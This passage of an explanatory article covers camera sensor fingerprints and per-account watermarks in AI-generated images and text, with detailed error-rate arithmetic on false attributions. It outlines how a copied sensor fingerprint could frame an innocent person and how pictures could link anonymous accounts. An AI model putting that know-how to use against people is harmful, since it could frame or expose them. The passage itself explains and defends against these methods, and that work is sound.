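Flickr was also an unusual sample because people upload their best pictures. To test badly exposed pictures, Martin and colleagues took 8,400 photos with 28 phones, photographing each scene at normal exposure, too dark and too bright. With normal exposure, the method found every true match and made false matches in 0.08% of comparisons. With dark pictures, false matches rose to 0.54%, and the method missed about 14% of true matches. With bright pictures, it missed 17%, though false matches became rarer. The figures varied widely by phone model. On Google's Pixel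 2, the method recognized almost none of the dark or bright pictures.

An examiner might try to fix this by also using dark pictures to estimate the fingerprint. With them, the method found nearly every true match but wrongly matched about 16% of pictures from other phones.

### In court

Police forces and intelligence services use the technique through software such as PRNU Compare Professional, from the Netherlands Forensic Institute, and Amped Authenticate, from Fontani's company. Investigators often use it in child sexual exploitation cases, where a match can show that a suspect's camera took the pictures, so the suspect may have done more than download them. The FBI has its own program, FINDCamera, based on the 2009 method.

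Iuliani and colleagues cite *United States v. Railey*, a 2011 case in a federal court in Alabama, as an example of sensor fingerprints being used in evidence. Martin and colleagues describe a trial from the same year, probably the same one, that ended with a 45-year prison sentence. An expert witness gave a false-positive rate of one in a million, based on the Flickr pictures. The overall rate published in 2009 works out to about 24 in a million, and the rate for dark pictures in the 2024 test is about 5,400 in a million. A very high score could justify a lower-than-average figure, so the expert was not necessarily wrong, and there is no sign that the match was false. But a jury that hears "one in a million" is unlikely to ask whether anyone has tested the method on pictures as dark as the ones in evidence.

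American federal courts consider a technique's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert testimony. For sensor fingerprints, a useful rate would have to come from the same model, software version and kind of picture as those in the case. Measuring one takes a lot of work. Loison and colleagues searched more than 37,000 pictures to find 30 phones with sufficiently similar settings for their experiment, and the next software update could change the results.

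### Hiding a fingerprint and copying one

Someone who wants to avoid being identified could try to remove the fingerprint from a picture, but this is hard because the pattern covers the whole image. Goljan, Fridrich and Chen add in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification* that too much processing can leave traces, from which an examiner can tell that somebody has altered the file. But ordinary phone features can weaken the fingerprint by accident. When a phone merges several exposures, it shifts parts of the picture slightly, so the pattern no longer lines up with the reference. Artificial blur smooths the pattern away and adds new noise.

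Copying a fingerprint is a more serious threat to innocent people. Suppose Eve wants to frame Alice. She downloads pictures that Alice has posted, estimates the fingerprint of Alice's camera from them, and adds it to an incriminating picture from another camera. The standard test can then report a match with Alice's camera. Eve doesn't need access to that camera, and there is no secret key to steal, because the posted pictures contain the pattern.

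Alice can defend herself with what Goljan and colleagues call the triangle test, because Eve's copy is imperfect. Eve averaged the residuals of the pictures she downloaded, so her copy contains the sensor's pattern plus a little of each picture's random noise, which is different in every shot. If the incriminating picture shares some of that noise with one of Alice's holiday photos, the two cannot simply be separate shots from the same camera.

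To run the test, Alice takes new pictures with her camera and makes a clean fingerprint from them. This fingerprint, the residual of one of her old pictures and the residual of the suspicious picture form the three corners of the triangle. She measures how strongly each residual correlates with the clean fingerprint. She then multiplies the two values and adjusts for the content of the two pictures to predict how strongly the residuals should correlate with each other if they share only the sensor's pattern. A correlation well above the prediction shows that Eve used that old picture.

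Goljan and colleagues tried this with two Canon cameras and six forged pictures. They set the test to wrongly flag one innocent picture in a thousand. When Eve had used 20 of Alice's pictures, the test identified all of them in every forgery. When she had used 100, it identified between 20% and 76%, depending on the forged picture, because each source contributed less to the average. Alice can recover some of that loss by testing old pictures jointly. In one example with 100 source pictures, she tested 40 old pictures together, about half of which Eve had used, and this exposed the forgery 99% of the time. If Eve forges two or more pictures with the same copied fingerprint, Alice can also test the forgeries against each other without knowing which pictures Eve downloaded.

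This makes framing someone riskier than it first appears, but to expose the forgery, Alice needs her camera, her old pictures and an expert who thinks to run the test. People who post hundreds of pictures are the easiest to frame convincingly, since more source pictures give Eve a better copy and make the test less reliable. Forging an AI provider's watermark raises related problems, although a secret key may protect the watermark.

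### Linking accounts through their pictures

Investigators can sometimes link two social-media accounts to the same phone without having the phone, by using software to compare the sensor fingerprints in the pictures each account posts. *A Hybrid Approach to Video Source Identification* (2017) describes a man who posts criminal videos from an anonymous account and everyday photographs under his own name on another platform. If he uses one phone for both, the sensor pattern can connect the accounts. The pattern is one of the few traces that survive when platforms shrink and compress files.

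Several experiments suggest that this works on a small scale. Bertini, Sharma and colleagues used 1,000 pictures from five phones, including two pairs of identical models, to match profiles across Facebook, Google+ and WhatsApp, with a success rate of 89.83% in the worst case (*Profile resolution across multilayer networks through smartphone camera fingerprint*). Rouhi, Bertini and colleagues reported an average sensitivity of 98.5% and specificity of 99.5% (*Social network forensics through smartphones and shared images*, 2019).

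The most detailed of these studies is *No Matter What Images You Share, You Can Probably Be Fingerprinted Anyway*, by Rouhi, Bertini and Montesi (2021). They collected 4,500 pictures from 18 phones, including original files and copies shared through Facebook, WhatsApp, Telegram or Google Currents. Their software sorted the pictures by phone, both within a platform and across platforms. Its F1 score reached 0.91, where 1 means no false or missed links between pictures.

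The title overstates what the experiment can support. The software had to be given the number of phones. Rouhi and colleagues also assume that police have already narrowed the search to a few suspects, and they write that searching all of Facebook would be infeasible. The phones were old models, such as the iPhone 6 and Galaxy S4, without the processing that now makes different phones' fingerprints match. The realistic danger for a person with an anonymous account is that someone who already suspects them will compare the account's pictures with their public ones.

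### An identifier that nobody issued

Like an attribution mark, a sensor fingerprint can help link a picture to a person, but no one assigns it, and no company keeps a table that connects fingerprints to customers. An investigator who has only an anonymous picture therefore can't look up a name, and needs either a suspect's camera or pictures the suspect is known to have taken. Police can build collections of fingerprints from seized phones, but these cover only people who have already come to their attention. An AI provider's account table covers every customer, so its investigators can begin without a suspect, although they then risk false matches among perhaps a billion accounts.

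The missing table protects photographers from being identified in bulk, but it also means that nobody controls how the fingerprint is used. A provider can delete its account table or change its keys, but Alice cannot change her sensor's pattern without replacing her camera. A stranger can also compare her pictures without anyone's permission.

A correct match identifies only the device, as a printer's serial number does. Still, finding the matching phone in a suspect's pocket is often stronger evidence of who took a picture than an account name is of who typed a prompt. AI image generators have no sensor whose flaws could link a picture to a user's device, so a provider that wants its pictures to be traceable to an account has to add an identifier.

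## How is an account identifier hidden in an AI-generated image or text?

A provider can hide an account identifier in AI-generated content in three ways. It can write a number into a picture after the model generates it, use a different secret key for each account while the model generates the content, or give each user a slightly different model. The last method changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

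| Design | What the provider adds | What changes in the output | How the provider reads the mark | Cost of a new account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload written after generation | A number | The colors of the finished image, very slightly | A decoder recovers the number, and the provider looks it up | One row in the account table |
| Separate key for each account | A secret key | Which of several suitable words or patterns the model picks | Software tests the content against every key | One key, and one more test in every search |
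| Weights altered for each user | A number built into the user's copy of the model | Every image that the copy makes | A decoder recovers the number and compares it with those already assigned | One altered copy of the model |

### Writing a number into a finished picture

*InvisMark* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft system that hides a number, or payload, in any high-resolution image. The system is designed to recover lost Content Credentials, so the number leads to a stored manifest and not directly to a customer. The same method would work for an account number or request identifier.

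The system consists of two neural networks, an encoder that hides the bits and a decoder that reads them. The encoder spreads the bits over a grid and enlarges the grid to match a shrunken copy of the picture. It uses the grid and the shrunken picture to compute a residual, a faint layer of color changes. It then scales the residual up to the size of the original picture and adds it to the original. The decoder is an ordinary image-recognition network with a new last layer, which produces one value for each hidden bit.

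Xu and colleagues trained both networks together on 100,000 pictures from the image generator DALL·E 3. Training minimized a weighted sum of two errors:

L = α_q L_q + α_r L_r

L_q measures how much the marked picture differs from the original, and L_r measures how badly the decoder reads the bits. The two goals conflict because a stronger residual is easier to read but also easier to see. The researchers therefore began with a low weight on picture quality so the decoder could learn to find a signal, and raised that weight once it could.

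They added damage only after that, using a list of 14 kinds that included JPEG compression, blur, rotation by up to 10 degrees and crops that removed up to a quarter of the picture. Every 200 training steps, they tested the decoder on all 14 and trained on the two it handled worst until the next test. Cropping and rotation were so hard to learn that adding them earlier could have made the training fail.

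The largest payload Xu and colleagues tested has 256 bits. With this payload, marked pictures had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 48 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of one brightness level on a scale of 255. Viewers will rarely notice this change, although the researchers found occasional faint artifacts in large uniform areas such as clear skies.

Half of the 256 bits hold a UUID, a standard 128-bit identifier. The rest are check bits from an error-correcting code, which the software uses to find and correct the bits it misread. The table shows how often the decoder read individual bits correctly and how often the software recovered the whole identifier after correction. DIV2K is a collection of high-resolution photographs.

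| Damage | Bits correct, DALL·E 3 | Identifier recovered, DALL·E 3 | Bits correct, DIV2K | Identifier recovered, DIV2K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 97.7% | 92.7% | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Brightness change | 99.6% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 97.6% |
| Rotation | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Crop and resize | 99.7% | 99.4% | 97.9% | 95.2% |

Using the check bits to correct errors, the software recovered 92.7% of the 128-bit identifiers after JPEG compression. Without correction, an identifier would survive only about 5% of the time (0.977^128), assuming each bit independently had a 97.7% chance of being right.

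The decoder misread about six of the 256 bits in an average compressed picture. Xu and colleagues used a BCH code, and a standard BCH code of almost this size can repair any 18 errors, so errors spread evenly across pictures would almost never exceed that limit. The remaining failures must come from a minority of pictures with far more errors than average. A provider that knows only the average bit accuracy can't tell how large that minority is.

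### What Google's payload is for

SynthID-O, the version of its image watermark that Google DeepMind offers to partners, carries 136 bits, about half as many as InvisMark's largest payload. An account number takes up far fewer bits than either provides. A provider with a billion accounts could use 30 of the 136 bits for the number and the other 106 for error correction.

Some of the hidden bits would have to be used for error correction. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O without error correction on 10,000 photographs and 30 everyday changes, such as filters, added text and rotations. It read 99.6% of bits correctly on average. When they combined several changes at their most severe settings, accuracy fell to 89.5%, or about 14 wrong bits per picture.

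The released version of InvisMark, which carries 100 bits, did much worse in the same tests. It read 79.3% of bits correctly on average, where guessing would give 50%, and only 95% when the pictures were just resized. Xu and colleagues had reported more than 97% under every kind of damage on their list. These results don't contradict each other, because Xu and colleagues tested larger pictures with the same kinds of damage they had used in training, while Google's list was longer and included combinations. Google was also comparing its own product with its competitors'. A bit accuracy therefore means little unless the reader knows which changes were tested, and no test covers everything people do to pictures online.

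Gowal and colleagues criticize earlier research for paying little attention to what a payload should contain. Researchers who simulated users seem to have written a plain user number into the picture with no redundancy. Google's payload has to serve several generative models as well as business customers, and its contents depend on who runs the software. If Google publishes the software, anyone can mark pictures, so payloads that depend on private keys become more important.

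SynthID-Image also separates detecting a mark from reading its payload. One output of its decoder gives a score for whether a mark is present, and other outputs give the payload's bits. A service can therefore check whether Google's AI made an image without reading the payload. To identify the payload, Gowal and colleagues suggest that software test the bits statistically against the payloads in use. If a damaged image is compatible with more than one payload, the software can return no answer.

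Adding an account requires almost no extra resources under this design because the encoder and decoder stay the same. Gowal and colleagues aim for marking to add less than 10% to the time it takes to generate a picture. Changing the design later is harder because pictures already online keep their original marks. A provider can update its decoder at any time, but it must keep supporting every old version.

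### A different model for each user

Adding the identifier after generation works only while the provider controls the computer, because a customer who runs the model on their own machine can skip that step. *OmniMark* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts the identifier into the model itself.

The method applies to latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. These models create a picture in a compressed form, which a component called the image decoder then turns into pixels. Because every picture passes through the decoder, changing the decoder's weights can mark all the pictures a model produces.

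Fei and colleagues modified nine layers of the image decoder. In each training step, they drew a random 48-bit fingerprint, which small networks converted into multipliers for the weights in those layers. The modified decoder then reconstructed a photograph, and a separate network was trained to read the fingerprint from the result. Training rewarded faithful pictures and correct readings, so the system learned to handle any fingerprint.

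To add a customer, the developer picks an unused fingerprint, runs the small networks once and multiplies the weights. This takes less than a tenth of a second, whereas earlier methods had to train every copy separately. Before delivery the developer merges the extra parts into ordinary layers, so the customer's copy runs at normal speed and does not look unusual. The developer keeps the network that reads fingerprints.

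Forty-eight bits are enough to distinguish about 281 trillion copies. The marked pictures differ from unmarked ones by roughly seven brightness levels, compared with one for InvisMark. The larger difference matters less here because the customer never sees an unmarked version, and standard measures of realism and prompt fit barely changed.

To trace a picture, the developer reads its 48 bits and compares them with each assigned fingerprint. Fei and colleagues require at least 42 matching bits, so that an unmarked picture has about a 5 in 100 million chance of matching a given fingerprint. This figure assumes that the bits read from an unmarked picture are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Gowal and colleagues warn that this is usually untrue, and prefer to set thresholds by testing large numbers of real pictures.

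OmniMark's design also assumes that users don't know about the fingerprint. Printer manufacturers could rely on users' ignorance for almost twenty years, but an AI developer that publishes its method cannot. The fingerprint identifies a copy of the model, so if a customer passes that copy on or somebody steals it, everything it generates will still be traced to that customer.

Altered weights have little advantage over a written payload for a provider that generates pictures on its own servers, and the servers would have to switch weights between customers. The design makes more sense for companies that license their models to others.

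### Hiding a signal in the choice of words

Software can't adjust a finished text as safely as a finished picture, because changing even a few words can alter what a passage means, as Ren and colleagues point out. Most text watermarking methods therefore add the mark while the model is generating the text.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, then draws one at random. The best-known way to bias that draw is the green-list rule from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023). Before each draw, software uses the previous token and a secret key to split the vocabulary at random into two halves, a green list and a red list. It then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. The split changes at every step, so no token is always favored.

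Suppose a model is equally likely to write "quick" or "fast", and only "fast" is green. Adding 2 to the score for "fast" multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 50% to 88%. Either word suits the sentence, so the reader has no reason to suspect anything.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens and asks whether there are too many for chance. With lists of equal size, the test is:

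z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

T is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones. About half the tokens in text written without the key should be green, which gives a z near 0. A passage of 200 tokens with 130 green ones scores (130 − 100) / √50, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000. If the rule bans red tokens altogether, 16 tokens are enough to reach the threshold.

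### One key for each account

The green-list mark carries no payload, so a provider that wants to use it to identify accounts needs a separate key for each one. The provider can calculate each key from a master secret and the account number, so new accounts need no extra setup. Having many keys doesn't slow generation, because the model uses only the key of the customer making the request.

Reading a mark takes a lot of computation because the provider has to rebuild the green lists once for every account. For a passage of 300 tokens and a billion accounts, that is 300 billion lookups. A computer that managed ten million a second would need more than eight hours, and a thousand such computers working together would need half a minute. That is practical for a police request about one threatening letter, but far too slow for a platform that wants to check every post.

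Searching more keys also makes an accidental match more likely. At a threshold of 4, an unmarked passage would match about 30 of every million keys. The provider can compensate with a stricter threshold, which requires a fairly modest amount of extra text. With a billion keys, a threshold of about 6.7 would keep the chance of any accidental match near 1%. If every token were chosen from two equally likely candidates, about 69% of marked tokens would be green, and the average score would reach 4 after 110 tokens and 6.7 after 310.

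### Spelling out an account number

A multi-bit watermark avoids the search. The provider can assign each token to one bit of the account number and favor the green half of the vocabulary when that bit is 1 and the red half when it is 0. The detector groups the tokens by bit and takes a majority vote within each group to recover that bit. It needs only one key and one pass through the text, however many accounts there are.

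This method needs a lot of text because each bit is decided by a separate vote, and every vote must be correct to recover the number. With a 30-bit number and 330 tokens, each bit gets 11 tokens. If each token again has a 69% chance of landing in the favored half, a single vote is correct 91% of the time, but all 30 are correct in only about 6% of passages. With 990 tokens, that figure rises to 71%. Testing separate keys works with much less text because every token counts toward the same decision, but it takes more computing.

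Error-correcting codes help in text, as they do in images. Designs from 2025 and 2026 treat the whole passage as one coded message instead of a series of separate votes, and researchers have reported recovering several bytes from a few hundred tokens. The limit of a few bits that experts gave for text in 2024 is therefore out of date, at least for prose in which the model has many words to choose from. Three bytes can distinguish about 17 million accounts, and four about 4 billion.

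*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Aloni Cohen, Alexander Hoover and Gabe Schoenbach, 2024) shows how to build a multi-bit watermark from any zero-bit watermark that meets certain conditions, by encoding the payload in the choice of keys. For a 30-bit account number, the provider creates 60 keys, two for each position, with one standing for 0 and the other for 1. The model writes in blocks, and for each block the software picks a position at random and uses the key that matches the account number there. To read the number, the provider tests the text against all 60 keys. If it finds the key for "position 7, value 1", the seventh bit is 1.

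This method needs only 60 tests instead of a billion, but it requires a long text. The software picks positions at random, so it takes about 120 blocks on average to cover all 30. If a block needed 100 tokens to be detectable, that would be 12,000 tokens, or roughly 9,000 words. An error-correcting code can reduce this length by tolerating missing positions. Finding any of the 60 keys in a shorter excerpt still shows that the text came from the model.

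The word "adaptive" in the title refers to how people use chatbots. Earlier proofs covered a single answer, but a real user reads one answer, asks for changes and pastes pieces together. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach proved that their mark can survive this. They also dealt with users who work together. If Alice's number begins 0011 and Bob's begins 0101, a document made from both their outputs could yield 0001, which might be Carol's. To prevent this, they used a fingerprinting code, a set of numbers chosen so that any mixture from a limited group can still be traced to at least one member. Such codes are much longer than plain account numbers, and their length grows with the square of the group's size, so the provider needs still more text.

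### Why predictable text has so little room

All these text schemes depend on the model having more than one plausible way to continue. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work that has reached the word "Principia". The next word has to be "Mathematica", so it cannot carry a watermark signal.

Under the green-list rule, the signal is much weaker when one word is far more likely than the alternatives. Suppose the right word has a probability of 99% and an alternative has 1%. If only the alternative is green, the same boost that took "fast" from 50% to 88% raises the alternative's probability to just 7%. Averaged over all the ways the two words can be assigned to the lists, 51.7% of tokens would be green, compared with 69% when the words are equally likely. The average score would then take almost 14,000 tokens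 to reach 4, instead of 110.

A stronger boost would help, but it would also make the model write wrong words. Even a perfect design is limited by the entropy of each word choice, which is the average number of bits the choice can carry. A choice between two equally likely words can carry at most one bit, while a choice between words with probabilities of 99% and 1% can carry only about 0.08 bits. Three hundred tokens this predictable could carry about 24 bits in total, too few for a 30-bit account number even if the watermark used all the randomness in the text.

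Real text lies between these extremes, but much of it is predictable. A conference poster by Tsur and colleagues reports that in more than 90% of cases, a language model gives a single next token a probability above one half. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) names computer code as an especially hard case because the next token is often nearly certain. The same is true of arithmetic, and of quotation and proofreading, where most of the words come from an existing text.

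An image has far more room for an identifier than a text does. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 color values, so even a 256-bit payload leaves about 3,000 values for each bit. An email, by comparison, may contain only 200 tokens.

### textGrain and its detection rates

OpenAI announced its approach to text watermarking in October 2026, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Its watermark, textGrain, is designed to leave a signal without changing the model's probabilities on average. The green-list rule does change them, and in the example above it would raise the average probability of the unlikely word from 1% to 2.3%.

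OpenAI explains that at each step, its software creates several adjusted sets of probabilities that average to the model's original ones. The secret key selects a set, and the model draws its next token at random using that set's probabilities. If two words are equally likely, one set might give them probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the other 20% and 80%. If the original probabilities are 99% and 1%, the sets can differ only slightly, with at most 98% and 2% in one and 100% and 0% in the other.

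*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) gives the mathematics for software that sorts the vocabulary into blocks and uses the key to give each block a random score for each set. The software then shifts probability toward blocks with high scores, subject to an "entropy budget" that limits how much of the model's natural randomness the key can replace. This limit keeps answers varied. Under an older method, Gumbel-max, the key determines each token completely, so the same prompt tends to produce the same answer.

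The detector rebuilds the scores and converts the score of each token's block into a percentile Y between 0 and 1. It then adds them up:

S = −Σ log(1 − Y)

In unmarked text, each token contributes 1 on average, so 200 tokens should total about 200. In marked text, high percentiles are more common, so the total is larger. A threshold of about 234 for 200 tokens gives a false-positive rate of 1%.

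Preserving variety in this way makes the mark harder to find. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee compared how uncertain the next token must be for the mark to remain detectable as texts get longer. In an unedited text of 10,000 tokens, Gumbel-max can work when the most likely token has a probability of roughly 99.99% or lower, while textGrain in its default form needs that probability to be about 99% or lower. They attribute textGrain's weaker detection to its small, fixed number of sets, because they could construct another scheme that keeps the same amount of randomness without this weakness.

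Better engineering may not improve watermarks much for ordinary prose, though. *TextSeal2* (2026) presents a competing watermark with a simpler way of controlling its strength. On 5,169 sets of next-token probabilities from a language model, the watermark achieved on average 97% of the best possible signal for a weak mark, and it performed about as well as textGrain in experiments. If two quite different designs are both close to the limit, the text itself is the remaining obstacle to a stronger signal.

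OpenAI's results are consistent with this. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. It did substantially worse on mathematics.

Detection also depends on the language of the text. OpenAI wrote 500 English prompts, translated them into the other 23 official languages of the European Union and measured detection in each language. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in 69.0% of Spanish texts, the best result, and 42.2% of Romanian texts, the worst. OpenAI then strengthened the mark in languages that had scored below 60%, which raised their detection rates.

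All these figures concern only whether a mark is present. OpenAI's detector does not identify a user, and the company says its marks contain no details about the user, the organization or the prompt. Anthropic says the same of its text watermark.

Identifying one account among a billion would be much harder than the published rates suggest. If OpenAI gave every account its own key and, as before, accepted a 1% chance that an unmarked text would match at least one key, each key would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100 billion, rather than one in a hundred. If detection scores followed a bell curve and grew with length in the usual way, a Spanish text would need to be nearly six times as long as those in OpenAI's test to have an even chance of leading to the right account. A Romanian text, without the strengthening, would need to be about ten times as long.

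## How often would the wrong account be named?

Attribution can fail in three ways. The software may name an account for a picture that carries no mark, find a real mark but name the wrong customer, or give no answer. The first two are false attributions. A provider can make them rarer with a stricter threshold, but the software will then give no answer for more pictures. Each extra account also adds another chance of an accidental match.

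### The closest string wins

*Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), later accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, was the first systematic study of the problem. In its design, the provider gives each new user a string of 64 bits and hides it in every picture the user generates. To trace a picture, software reads 64 bits from it and compares them with every user's string. It names the user whose string matches best, but only if at least 90% of the bits (58 of 64) agree.

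Users with similar strings are easy to confuse, so the provider should assign strings that differ in many positions. Finding the best string for each new user is NP-hard, so no known exact method stays fast as the problem grows. One exact method took more than eight hours to choose 16 strings. Jiang and colleagues use an approximation that starts from a random string, finds the existing string most like it, flips some of the new string's bits where the two agree, and repeats. This approximation took 24 milliseconds per user. Among 100,000 strings, the most similar pair agreed in 47 positions with this method, compared with 56 when the strings were chosen at random.

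Suppose Alice's string and Bob's agree in 47 positions and differ in 17. Software can attribute Alice's picture to Bob only if it misreads at least 11 of those 17 bits and makes few mistakes elsewhere. If the strings differed in only eight positions, misreading five of those bits could be enough.

### Results for marked pictures

Jiang and colleagues simulated 100,000 users and marked 100 pictures for each, using images from Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL·E 2. When nobody had edited the pictures, the method traced more than 94% of each user's pictures to the right user, and the share was below 98% for fewer than 0.1% of users. Average accuracy stayed close to 100% with a million users.

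The decoder reads some users' strings more accurately than others. With HiDDeN, one of the three watermarks in the study, longer strings made this disparity worse. For the 1% of users whose strings were read least accurately, the decoder read 97% of bits correctly with 48-bit strings, but only 84% with 80-bit strings.

Attribution also worked after moderate compression, noise, blur and brightness changes. With JPEG compression, accuracy dropped sharply only below a quality setting of 40, where image quality also deteriorated quickly.

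When a mark is damaged, the software usually names no one. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, gave each user a slightly different image generator with its own 48-bit string. They made 100,000 pictures with 1,000 of these generators and added unused strings to simulate more users. With 100,000 users, the software identified the right one for 98% of unedited pictures, but for only 40% after a combination of cropping, brightening and compression. It never named the wrong user, and it named no one for the other 60% of the edited pictures.

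A looser matching rule produces more mix-ups. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024) introduced AudioSeal, a watermark for speech with a 16-bit payload. Its software first tests whether a recording carries a mark, then picks the closest string in use, however poor the match. With 10,000 strings in use, it picked the wrong one for 11.84% of the recordings in which it had detected a mark, averaged over a range of edits. Sixteen bits allow only 65,536 strings, so a typical string in use differed from two or three others by one bit.

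Published accuracy figures can hide this difference. The AudioSeal team counts correct attributions among all recordings, while *XAttnMark* (2025), which presents a rival system, counts them only among recordings in which the software detected a mark. A recording in which the software detects no mark therefore lowers AudioSeal's figure but not XAttnMark's.

### An unmarked picture and a billion accounts

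A decoder produces bits whether or not a picture has a mark. Jiang and colleagues measured a false-match rate of nearly zero, but they tested only 1,000 unmarked images. Even if none of those had matched an account, the true rate could be as high as about 0.37%, so the risk for a large provider has to be calculated rather than measured from this test.

Assume that an unmarked picture yields 64 bits as random as coin flips. There are 2^64 possible results, and the number that agree with one particular account's string in at least 58 positions is:

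C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,6) = 83,278,001

Here C(64,k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits disagree. The chance of matching that account is therefore 83,278,001 / 2^64, or about 4.5 in a trillion. With a billion accounts, the chance of matching at least one is:

1 − (1 − 4.5 × 10⁻¹²)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.45%

A million unmarked pictures would therefore produce about 4,500 false attributions. The result depends heavily on the threshold:

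| Bits that must agree | Chance that an unmarked picture matches someone | False attributions per million unmarked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 64 of 64 | 1 in 18 billion | 0.00005 |
| 62 of 64 | 1 in 9 million | 0.1 |
| 60 of 64 | 1 in 27,000 | 37 |
| 58 of 64 | 0.45% | 4,500 |
| 56 of 64 | 24% | 243,000 |

### Three ways to lower the risk

A longer payload makes an accidental match much less likely. If the provider used 128 bits and still required 90% of them to agree, the chance of an accidental match among a billion accounts would fall to about one in 13 trillion. But the provider would have to hide twice as many bits, which makes each bit harder to read or the mark easier to see.

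A separate test for the mark's presence also helps. If it wrongly finds a mark in only 0.1% of unmarked pictures, 1,000 in a million reach the matching stage, and four or five of those lead to a named account. This works only if the test stays accurate on edited files. In *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026), researchers passed unmarked synthetic speech eight times through EnCodec, an AI-based audio compressor. AudioSeal's detector then flagged between 45.9% and 75.3% of the recordings as marked, depending on which model had produced the speech. AudioSeal's original matching rule would attribute every flagged recording to someone.

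Error correction mainly reduces the number of cases in which no account is named. It doesn't by itself prevent false attributions, because correcting up to six misread bits out of 64 amounts to accepting any match of at least 58 bits. With a billion accounts, the risk of a false attribution is again 0.45%.

TrustMark is a family of image watermarks with error correction. Its detectors report a mark whenever they can correct the bits into a valid message. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) reports tests on 85 unmarked images, each in four versions. Between 5.9% and 15.3% of the images produced at least one false alarm, depending on the TrustMark variant.

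Most such false alarms need not lead to a customer if the provider leaves most of the possible payload numbers unused. The TrustMark payload in these tests had 61 bits, enough for 2.3 quintillion numbers. If a provider scattered a billion account numbers at random over that range, a random payload would match a real account less than once in two billion times. If the provider used nearly all the numbers, almost every false alarm would identify a customer.

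### Decoder bits are not coin flips

Like OmniMark, *CLaW* (2026), a system for tracing images to users, sets its threshold by treating the bits from an unmarked picture as coin flips. But training a decoder to recover bits from marked pictures doesn't make its output random on unmarked ones. One bit might usually be 1 for pictures with bright skies. If another bit also depends on bright skies, the two will tend to change together.

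Fernandez and colleagues found that one bit from their decoder was a 1 about 95% of the time on unmarked images. They added a final step that shifts and mixes the outputs to make them more balanced and less correlated. With this step, the most lopsided bit was a 1 in 68% of cases, compared with 52% in a simulation of fair coin flips. They then compared 1.4 million unmarked photographs with ten strings, and the false-match rate closely followed the coin-flip formula. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a worse case, the audio watermark WavMark, whose decoder outputs 0 so often on genuine recordings that the theoretical guarantee fails in practice.

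Jiang and colleagues allow for lopsided bits in their upper limit on false matches:

false-match rate ≤ 1 − Pr(X < 58)^N

N is the number of accounts, and X is the number of agreeing bits when each bit's chance of agreeing is 50% plus an allowance for bias. With an allowance of five percentage points, the limit is 6% for 100 million accounts and about 46% for a billion.

These limits overstate the risk if the provider assigns strings at random. They are calculated as if every bit leaned toward every account's string, but about half the strings have a 0 in any given position and the rest have a 1. A random string matches any fixed set of bits as often as coin flips would, so the average risk over all possible assignments stays at 0.45%, however biased the decoder is.

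Bias does change which accounts get named. If a decoder independently gave a 0 nine times in ten at each position, an account whose string was all zeros would match 54% of unmarked pictures, while an account with mostly ones would almost never match. Numbering customers in order would be especially risky, because the first billion account numbers in a 64-bit payload all begin with at least 34 zeros and so would lie close to that decoder's usual output.

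Bias also makes repeated matches less convincing, as shared noise patterns do with phones. Ten unmarked pictures from an anonymous profile could all point to Alice because the decoder produces her string most often.

Gowal and colleagues prefer to set thresholds by testing real unmarked pictures. This avoids the coin-flip assumption but needs a lot of data. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that a detector would have to check 3,688 independent items without a false alarm to show that its false-alarm rate is below one in a thousand.

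### From an error rate to an accusation

The figure of 0.45% is the share of unmarked pictures that lead to a name. The share of named accounts that are wrong can be far higher, because it also depends on how many of the pictures came from the provider in the first place. Bayes' rule gives the relationship:

share of attributions that are wrong = f(1 − m) / [f(1 − m) + cm]

Here, m is the share of checked pictures that carry the provider's marks, f is the false-match rate for unmarked pictures, and c is the share of marked pictures that the software attributes correctly. The formula leaves out mix-ups between users, which were rare in the image tests. The table assumes that a provider checks a million pictures, with f at 0.45% and c at 90%.

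| Pictures with the provider's mark | Correct attributions | False attributions | Share of attributions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 2,250 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 4,455 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 4,496 | 83% |

The same software could therefore be reliable for pictures that investigators already have good reason to connect with the provider, but dangerous for screening everything on a social network. In the middle row, adding a presence test that only 0.1% of unmarked pictures pass would cut the share of attributions that are wrong to about one in 2,000, if the test missed no marked pictures.

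### What a court would need to know

The error rate depends on how investigators found Alice. If they already suspected her because of other evidence and compared the picture only with her string, the chance of an accidental match is 4.5 in a trillion under the coin-flip assumption. If they found her by searching a billion accounts, the chance that an unmarked picture would match at least one account is 0.45%. A prosecutor who quoted the first figure after such a search would understate the risk of a false match by a factor of a billion.

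A threshold that is safe for checking one suspect can be useless for searching every account. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend comparing a picture with the payload the examiner expects. For a 100-bit mark, they require 74 matching bits, which a random string reaches less than once in a million tries. In a search of a billion accounts, the same threshold would match an unmarked picture to about 830 of them on average.

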